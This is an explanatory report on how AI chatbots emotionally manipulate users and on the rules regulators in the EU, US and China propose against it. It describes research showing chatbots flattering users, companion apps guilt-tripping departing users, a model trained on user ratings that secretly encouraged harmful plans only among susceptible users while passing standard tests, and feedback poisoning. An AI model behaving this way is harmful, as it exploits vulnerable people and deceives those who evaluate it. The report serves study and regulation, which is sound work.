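# Emotional manipulation by AI in marketing, politics and therapy: the rules and safeguards regulators have proposed

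## What emotional manipulation by AI means and who regulates it

Emotional manipulation by AI is the use of chatbots to influence what people buy, how they vote or how long they keep talking, by playing on their feelings in ways that bypass their judgment or exploit its weaknesses. Chatbots are programs that answer ordinary language with newly composed text or speech. About half of American adults use them, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). China and several US states have passed laws aimed at the problem since 2025. Elsewhere, regulators mostly rely on older or more general law.

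### Four kinds of influence

China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) begins with Zhao Jie, 27, who got angry after someone bumped into her on the subway but didn't call a friend or message her boyfriend. Suppose a commuter in that state tells a chatbot that she has had an awful day and is too tired to think. It replies with sympathy, then a few lines later suggests noise-cancelling headphones to make tomorrow's journey bearable and offers to charge them to her saved card. With different instructions from its operator, the chatbot might instead bring up a candidate who promises less crowded trains, or answer her goodnight with a line about missing her so that she stays another hour.

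Whether any of this is objectionable depends on how the reply influences her. Persuasion changes what people believe or do by means they can notice and weigh. A reply that gives the price of the headphones, describes what they do on a noisy train and mentions that the operator earns a commission is persuasion, and so is an openly offered discount. Deception creates a false belief, for instance that the sale ends at midnight when it does not. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, for instance by threatening to show her private messages to her employer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that coerced people still fully understand their situation and keep their capacity to decide, even though they have lost their options.

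Manipulation interferes with how a person makes a decision. For example, an AI system might classify a commuter as exhausted, have a stored note that she shops after bad days, and offer her headphones at that moment in the voice of a concerned friend. This would be manipulation even if everything the system said about the headphones were true.

Researchers use the terms "manipulation" and "persuasion" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion", while *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, broadly defined. The study's figures for "persuasive efficacy" may therefore include people who were moved by good arguments. The study also separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's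 reasoning, which every manipulation attempt causes under the study's definition. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, since its ban requires significant harm or the likelihood of it.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and what a rule covers depends a good deal on which one its drafters had in mind.

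Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine friends who know you love martinis and worry about your weight, and who post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. This is manipulation because you could not see their plan, even though the articles are accurate and the result is good for you. Friends who openly tempt you with martinis are not manipulating you on this account, although that is worse for your health. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is hard to define, and asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people need only a roughly correct idea of why a message is there. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings, that idea would be wrong and the influence hidden. The commuter's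 case looks similar, since she believes the sympathy is sincere and has no reason to suspect a commission.

A second account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes the problems with this definition. Taken literally, it covers hypnosis and an idealized kind of subliminal advertising, but very little of what people ordinarily complain about. If it is widened to every non-rational influence, it also includes graphic anti-smoking pictures and dressing up for a job interview. Counting some emotional appeals as rational brings back the original question of which ones are manipulative. The philosopher Massimo Renzo recently revised the account by dropping the idea of bypassing. He argues that manipulators exploit our reasoning so that we respond badly to the reasons we have.

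On the third account, which Joel Rudinow argued for in 1978, to manipulate people is to influence them by deception or by playing on some supposed weakness of theirs. This account fits the tired commuter most directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose self-control is worn down form intentions that do not reflect their considered values, although large replication attempts have found little of the laboratory effect behind this idea. Exhaustion is a situational vulnerability, meaning one that comes and goes with circumstances.

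The accounts disagree about open guilt trips. Suppose the chatbot answers the commuter's goodnight by telling her outright that it will be lonely and that she should stay. She can see what the message is for. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. In their view, if she cannot resist, it is coercion, and if she can resist but stays anyway, she has acted on a bad reason. On Rudinow's account it is manipulation, provided the message plays on a weakness such as loneliness or an overactive sense of obligation. Ordinary usage fits Rudinow's account, and the encyclopedia counts guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as a serious difficulty for the hidden-influence view.

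Anyone drafting a law against manipulation has to decide whether influence must be hidden to count. If the law covers only hidden influence, its remedy will tend to be disclosure, and a label saying "you are talking to an AI" does nothing about an open guilt trip. Defining manipulation as influence that either bypasses people's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it would cover both kinds. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition is available, but argues that an approximate one is enough for a legal right against manipulation.

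Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone means it to be hidden. This definition fits a human con artist but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the way these systems are built often makes it unclear who intended what. JCOTS also warns that a design feature can cause harm without the developer intending it.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes a reply by predicting one piece at a time and adding each to the text so far. Because people wrote the training text, the output sounds like a person. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) observe in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that this human-likeness often appears without anyone designing it, and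 that developers may be unable to control it fully. The sympathetic part of it is called "emulated empathy", which means language that resembles what a caring person would write and stirs the feelings such language usually does.

After this first training, developers tune the model. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's model so that its replies score higher. Because raters tend to like warmth and agreement, tuning can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. JCOTS describes the method as optimizing for engagement, which is slightly imprecise. The method optimizes for whatever the ratings reward, and engagement becomes a target if a company also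 trains on data about which replies kept users talking. This difference is important for regulators because developers can cause sycophancy by accident, but they choose whether to train on time spent.

The model itself ordinarily keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The app stores past chats, or short notes about the user (for example, that she lives alone, sleeps badly or has quarrelled with her sister), and adds some of that text to the new message before the model replies. The app also adds the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which users do not normally see. Some products also use activity in other apps to build a long-term profile of the user and adapt their tone to it, which JCOTS calls hyper-personalization. The push towards the headphones might come from the tuning, the system prompt or a stored note, and it is rarely possible to tell which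 from the reply alone.

### Why marketing, politics and therapy have separate rules

One chatbot can sell products, canvass for votes and counsel people in the same conversation. But lawmakers regulate each activity under separate laws, and there are decent reasons to keep those laws separate.

The harms differ across marketing, politics and therapy. A bad purchase costs money, but the buyer can often return it. A vote can't be taken back, and it affects other people too. Susser and colleagues argue that we may tolerate some interference with our choices as consumers, but that self-government in politics is more fundamental and needs a stronger defence. In therapy, bad advice to someone in a suicidal crisis can lead to their death.

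US constitutional law protects political speech most strongly and allows governments to prohibit misleading advertising. American legislatures therefore have the least room to restrict manipulation in politics, where it arguably does the most damage to self-government. A court might well uphold a restriction on emotional sales talk but strike down the same restriction on talk about a candidate.

A licensed therapist owes patients professional duties of confidentiality and competent care that a shop assistant does not owe customers. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, and they even debate whether a surgeon may say "90% survival" instead of "10% fatality" to nudge a patient towards an operation. A chatbot holds no licence, so a therapist's duties do not apply to it unless a law imposes them on the company. JCOTS found no established standards for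 chatbots that serve emotional or relational needs.

Some experimental evidence also supports the division. Akbulut and colleagues ran studies with 10,101 participants on public policy, finance and health, and found that the model's manipulative behaviour and effects differed between these domains. A developer that has tested its chatbot on investment choices has therefore learned little about how it will influence health decisions.

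Companion chatbots fit badly into this scheme. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, describe them as conversational agents for sustained social interaction, usually with a persistent persona, expressions of affection and a memory for personal details. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. They may sell things, express political opinions and listen to users' troubles, but people use them mainly for the relationship. The typical concern is emotional dependence, meaning reliance on the chatbot to a degree that harms users or displaces the people in their lives. Several legislatures have responded by creating a separate category for companion chatbots.

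The definition of an "AI companion" is contested. JCOTS considers the distinction between companions and general chatbots that people use for company meaningless for policy. It cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support use a product marketed for companionship. But it also cites research on simulated adolescent mental health emergencies, in which general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2% of the time. A law limited to products marketed as companions would therefore cover the type of chatbot that did worse in that research, but would miss most people who use AI for emotional support.

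### Who makes and enforces the rules

**The European Commission** proposes EU legislation, issues guidance on it, and can investigate and fine the largest online platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI models. National authorities do much of the remaining enforcement. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that the EU has no law specifically on AI companions. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act (on online platforms) and the General Data Protection Regulation may each apply to them.

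**US states** pass binding statutes, which their attorneys general typically enforce in court. More than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed such laws by the end of July, according to JCOTS. They did so despite a White House executive order discouraging burdensome state AI laws. The order exempts child-safety protections, which helps explain why several states concentrated on minors.

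**The Federal Trade Commission** (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its governing statute lets it seek injunctions and restitution, seek civil penalties in some cases, and write trade rules. Its consumer protection staff can also compel companies to hand over information. The agency's most familiar cases involve false claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service. A truthful offer timed to reach someone in a bad mood would be harder to challenge as deceptive, and the agency might have to argue that the practice was unfair.

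The FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, because products built to communicate like a friend or confidant may lead users, especially children and teens, to trust them. The inquiry is a study rather than a prosecution, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) cautions that such studies often take years to produce a public report.

**The Cyberspace Administration of China** writes binding rules for internet services and supervises the companies that provide them. With four other government bodies, it made the country's first dedicated rules on human-like AI interaction, which cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" but not customer service, work assistance, education or research (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). The rules address companies' aims more directly than most Western laws do. Providers may not make it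 their goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 (*中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026).

Whether a text from these bodies is binding depends on the stage it has reached. A proposal, such as either of the two chatbot bills that Virginia's legislature sent to JCOTS for study in 2026, binds nobody. An adopted law has passed through the whole procedure but may take effect later, so the number of states that have "passed" legislation can exceed the number where a company has duties today. A law in force has legal effect, as China's rules have had since 15 July 2026. In the EU, however, a regulation can enter into force before its provisions apply. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its ban on manipulative practices began to apply in February 2025.

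Proposals can still affect what companies do. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that in July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. A final version would only state how the agency interprets existing law and would not repeal any state's statute. But a company that changes its chatbot's replies to comply with a state law now has to consider whether the FTC will object.

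## Finding out how a chatbot influences an emotional user

An investigation into a manipulative chatbot usually starts with a transcript, often one that a user has complained about. The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not why. If the chatbot offered headphones to a tired commuter, the company may have built a system that detects tiredness and uses it to sell products, or the model may simply have matched a complaint about noise with a product. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the company's internal records: the full text the app sent to the model (including the system prompt and any stored notes), the output of any other software that processed the message, the experiments the company ran on its users, and the data it used to tune the model.

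### Reading the user's mood

Emotion inference means estimating a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or behaviour. One method uses a classifier, a separate program that developers train on examples people have labelled "sad", "angry" and so on. A text classifier analyses words and punctuation, while a voice classifier analyses features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. The classifier returns a score, such as 0.8 for "exhausted", and the app can respond by softening its tone or showing an offer.

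A language model can also respond to emotion without any separate step, because sympathetic words tend to follow "I've had an awful day" in the human writing it learned from.

An emotion classifier leaves good evidence, because the logs may hold a label, a score and a time, and the app's code will show what happens at each score. If there is no classifier, the investigator has to send the chatbot the same request many times, sounding calm in half of the messages and distraught in the other half, and check whether the offers or the urgency of the replies change. The test needs many messages because chatbots vary their replies at random.

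Critics doubt that emotion inference works at all. Much of the technology assumes that people everywhere show anger or disgust in the same way, a theory associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, but critics say that expression depends on culture and context. This objection is stronger for reading faces than for reading chats, where people often say how they feel. An unreliable classifier can still do harm, because a company can profit from making offers to people labelled "lonely" even if some of the labels are wrong.

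### Memory and simulated affection

An app with memory can use a weakness weeks after the user confided it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model with information about a user's emotional vulnerabilities could pick the appeals most likely to overcome that user's resistance. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but there is some evidence that personal information changes how models behave.

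Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each written for a particular invented user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier personal conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different invented user, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. So models seem to become more agreeable in personal contexts generally, even when the personal details belong to someone else. The study measured agreement in single replies, not whether models exploit a user's secrets.

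An investigator can use the stored notes as evidence. If the text the app sent to the model just before the headphones offer included a note that the commuter shops after bad days, the investigator can delete the note, rerun the message and see whether the offer disappears.

Simulated affection can come from the persona a company writes into the system prompt, from tuning, or from the human writing the developer trained the model on. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, collects examples of companies promoting it. Replika's website advertises "The AI companion who cares". An animated companion in xAI's Grok app opened by promising to take care of users and calling them "my favorite person". A greeting that appears before the user has typed anything can't be a reaction to the user's mood, so the script or the system prompt is the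 most likely source. Audible breaths and sighs in a voice product are also usually design choices.

Some users come to feel that the chatbot needs them. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, cites reports of people who felt guilty about neglecting their AI companions. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model and reinstated it within days after a backlash from attached users, and that Replika reversed its removal of erotic roleplay after users reacted as if they had lost a partner. Goutbeek argues that attachment makes it harder for users to switch to a competitor, which gives companies a reason to encourage it. But attachment doesn't show that a company set out to create it. Many people who end up in these relationships began by using a chatbot for work.

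### Sycophancy

A simple check for sycophancy is to describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side. If it tells both parties they behaved well, it is flattering at least one of them. An investigator can't find sycophancy by counting how often a chatbot agrees, because agreement is often the right response.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do. Across 11,587 queries, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The queries included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of them.

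The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or critical.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The difference in willingness was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologized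 or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions. The "dependence" in the title refers largely to this stated intention after a single exchange, which is weak evidence of emotional dependence. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite.

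Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce its effect on their judgment, and neither did replacing a warm tone with a machine-like one. A rule requiring a disclosure label or limiting a chatbot's friendliness would probably not have helped these participants.

### Goodbyes and the choice of moment

People often say goodbye to companion chatbots before closing the app, so the app can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the conversations with the most messages.

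They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The most common type, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Since the goodbyes came after only four exchanges, the tactics evidently don't require a long relationship.

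To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
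|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hint at something left to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, but this measures the number of messages, and the baseline is close to zero. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer, which is small for one person but could add up over millions of goodbyes. The participants were also paid, and said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who actually needed to leave.

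The hint at something left to say kept people chatting by making them curious, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. The researchers classified messages from 250 participants who kept writing. About three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt had no measurable role either, but 15 minutes is probably too short to start feeling guilty about a chatbot.

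The crude tactics, pleading and physical restraint, raised people's intention to quit, complain to others and hold the company legally liable. One participant wrote on Reddit that the companion's farewell "gave me the ICK". The curiosity hook kept people longest and caused no significant backlash, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A regulator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about the less effective tactics.

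Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, list steering users towards prolonged interaction as a chatbot dark pattern, a design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. An app could likewise use a goodbye, a late hour or a mood score to trigger a sales offer. De Freitas and colleagues measured time and messages, not purchases, so their results don't show how much a well-timed offer would sell.

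The timing of a chatbot's offers is relatively easy to investigate. A rule in the code or a setting in an advertising campaign may control it. Even if the model learned the timing in training, the logs will show offers clustering after certain kinds of message. If offers follow 12% of distressed messages and 3% of calm ones, the company needs to explain the difference.

### How tuning on approval produces manipulation

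A company can make a chatbot manipulative unintentionally. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in most tests before release, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

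Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between replies and found only a weak preference for agreement. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of this came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, the margin differed greatly depending on the source of the ratings. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they like, it was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was 2.3 points against.

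Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable replies into a chatbot's strong tendency to give them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a standard model of how people choose between replies, in which the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward score of each reply. If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, its reward score is about 0.20 higher. Tuning pushes the chatbot towards higher rewards, while a penalty, β, holds it close to its original behaviour. In theory, the best balance multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.20/β). If β is 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to give the two replies equally often would give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

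Training a model on users' ratings creates a further problem that training on paid annotators' ratings mostly doesn't. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, but it does have information about the user, and it can learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and repeatedly tuned it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

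In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background details suggesting they were gullible or overdependent. It encouraged their harmful plans but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model.

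To see why training can favour this outcome, suppose an honest reply gets an average rating of 0.70 from everyone, while a manipulative one gets 0.95 from 2% of users and 0.30 from the rest.

- Honest with everyone: 0.70
- Manipulative with everyone: 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.313
- Manipulative with the 2% only: 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.705

Training discourages manipulating everyone, because ratings would fall sharply, but it rewards manipulating only the susceptible 2%, because that raises the average rating by 0.005. Such a small change would hardly show in an overall rating. If the rating is the share of replies that get a thumbs-up, the company would need roughly 130,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and it would then look like a small improvement. About 30 ratings of each version would be enough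 among the susceptible users alone, but it is difficult to know which users those are.

Targeting yields a net gain only if the model identifies susceptible users fairly well. With these numbers, a manipulative reply gains 0.25 when the user is susceptible and loses 0.40 when the user is not, so more than about 62% of the people it manipulates have to be susceptible. Stored notes and emotional cues could make the model that accurate. An investigator who finds a handful of alarming transcripts should therefore check what those users have in common before accepting that the transcripts are random errors.

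Williams and colleagues simulated their users, since repeatedly training a chatbot to manipulate people and releasing it to them would be expensive and arguably unethical. They acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their result shows that ordinary training on approval can lead a chatbot to target particular users, but not how often commercial chatbots do so.

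A later experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that written criteria for a good reply, like user ratings, can unintentionally make a model sycophantic. Developers increasingly have a second language model judge replies against such criteria. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasized or suppressed them. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The increase is modest, but an investigator should ask for the judge's instructions as well as the user ratings. The experiment did not test whether a model would single out susceptible users.

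### Design, side effect or misuse by others

The same manipulative reply can have different causes, and each calls for a different remedy. If a company wrote "make the user feel guilty about leaving" into its system prompt, a regulator can penalize the company and order it to remove the instruction. If the behaviour emerged in training, there may be no instruction to remove, and the company has to change what it rewards in training and test the result. If an outsider caused the behaviour, the company may need to control what outsiders can change, and the outsider may also be liable.

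De Freitas and colleagues could not tell from their audit why some companion apps pressured users to stay when they said goodbye. Flourish did not, and the researchers take this as a sign that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai they talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users. A possessive farewell may come from a role that another user wrote. An investigator with access to the system could test this by running the same conversation without the character's description. If the possessive farewells stop, the description was responsible, and the investigator can ask why the platform promoted that character. If they continue, the company's own prompt or training is the more likely source.

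Outsiders can also interfere through the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that users with no special access could make a model spread false information to other people by submitting a small amount of malicious feedback. The paper tested false information, not emotional manipulation, but ratings meant to encourage either would enter training the same way. A company that trains on user ratings needs to screen them and record which ones it used, because without that record nobody will be able to trace the problem afterwards.

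Teo and colleagues argue that it is harder to hold the developer responsible for simulated empathy when users supply the feedback. This is true when a behaviour first appears unexpectedly, but less so afterwards, because the developer decides whether to train on ratings and usually compares versions of its product on real users before choosing one. Suppose a clingy farewell appears by accident, and the company keeps it because an experiment shows that it makes people stay in the app longer. The farewell is then a design choice, and the records of the experiment will show when the company made it.

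## Deciding who is vulnerable, and when

Rules against manipulation often give vulnerable people extra protection, so rule-makers have to decide who counts as vulnerable. They can list groups, such as children or people with disabilities, or circumstances, such as bereavement or debt. They can also protect everyone without defining vulnerability. The choice determines whether a tired commuter has any special claim to protection when a chatbot is selling headphones to her, since she belongs to no obvious group and her tiredness may pass by morning.

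### Groups, circumstances or everyone

EU consumer law mostly judges a sales practice by its effect on the "average consumer", an imaginary shopper who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive makes an exception for identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to distort only their decisions, and the trader could have foreseen this, a court considers its effect on an average member of the group instead. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also relies on a list: age, disability and a person's "specific social or economic situation".

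A list of vulnerable groups is easy to apply because a company usually knows whether it is marketing to children, and a court doesn't need evidence of anyone's state of mind at a particular moment. But group membership doesn't reliably predict who will give in to pressure. Many 75-year-olds are harder to sell to than an exhausted 30-year-old. A list can also miss people who have little in common except that a system has learned to exploit them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate 2% of its simulated users treated the others well, so an average consumer would have found it harmless. The 2% would get special protection only if a court accepted that they were an identifiable group.

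The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive and add personal circumstances to its list of what can make a consumer vulnerable. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 5(3) of the proposal keeps age and credulity, changes infirmity to disability, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The added words come from the existing rules on aggressive selling. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and two colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as belonging to a category, can make someone vulnerable.

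The difficulty is the word "gravity". *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticizes the proposal under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". It argues that vulnerability online is situational, and that exhaustion, loneliness, distress or money worries may all change how people respond to commercial pressure. A bereavement would probably be grave enough for Article 5(3), but a bad day at work would not, and the ordinary loneliness of someone who has just moved to a new city most likely would not either. A threshold has some merit, though, because almost everyone is tired at some point in the day, and without one a trader might have to treat everyone who shops in the evening as vulnerable.

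Protecting everyone avoids having to define who is vulnerable. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, supports stating explicitly in law that exploiting "digital vulnerability" breaches professional diligence, the standard of care traders owe consumers. The idea is that anyone is vulnerable to a system that monitors them closely and adapts to what it observes. The experiments on sycophancy and on companion apps' farewells give this some support, because the tactics worked even though the researchers did not select vulnerable people.

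A rule that covers all users has to be narrow, however, or it will forbid a lot of harmless behaviour. Users lose very little if chatbots are banned from begging them to stay. But a ban on mentioning products to anyone who sounds unhappy would stop a chatbot from recommending earplugs to someone who is upset that her neighbours keep her awake.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who counts as vulnerable | Debt, exhaustion or loneliness |
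|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Groups marked by infirmity, age or credulity | Not on the list |
| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Applies since February 2025 | People exposed by age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Serious debt may fit; exhaustion does not obviously fit |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 5(3) | Proposal | People affected by disability, age, credulity or a grave misfortune or circumstance | Any of them, if grave enough to impair judgment |

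### Whether fatigue makes people easier to influence

A rule that protects exhausted people assumes that exhaustion weakens their resistance. The best-known argument for this is the theory of ego depletion. In 1998, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In one of their experiments, students who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann applied the theory to persuasion in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation* (2007). They reasoned that arguing against a message takes a similar kind of effort, so people who have used up their self-control should find it harder to resist.

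The theory has done badly in large tests. Psychologists often measure an effect with d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) write that their own earlier analysis of the published experiments gave a d of 0.62. They add that another team corrected for bias in small studies and got a figure close to zero.

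Groups of laboratories then repeated the experiment, registering their methods in advance. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. They found an effect size (d) of 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. Critics objected that the tasks were not typical of depletion research. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, therefore asked specialists to suggest better ones and tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. They found a d of 0.06, not statistically significant.

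If the effect size (d) were 0.62, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen fresh one about 67% of the time. At 0.06, that falls to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A small ego depletion effect may still exist. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a significant d of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under preset rules, and when they put them back, d rose to 0.08 and became significant. An exploratory analysis also suggested a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (2021) that the 36-laboratory test is inconclusive. But even if the effect is real, it is a poor basis for a law because detecting it takes thousands of participants.

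These large replications measured outcomes such as persistence at puzzles, and the smaller experiments that measured persuasion had conflicting results. *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* reports three studies in which depleted people agreed more with a persuasive message but were no more likely to change their behaviour. In *Mindless resistance to persuasion*, Janssen and Fennis ran four experiments in which the situation offered people a simple rule of thumb for resisting. Those with low self-control complied less with a request and thought less of an advertised product, so tired people may automatically refuse as well as automatically agree.

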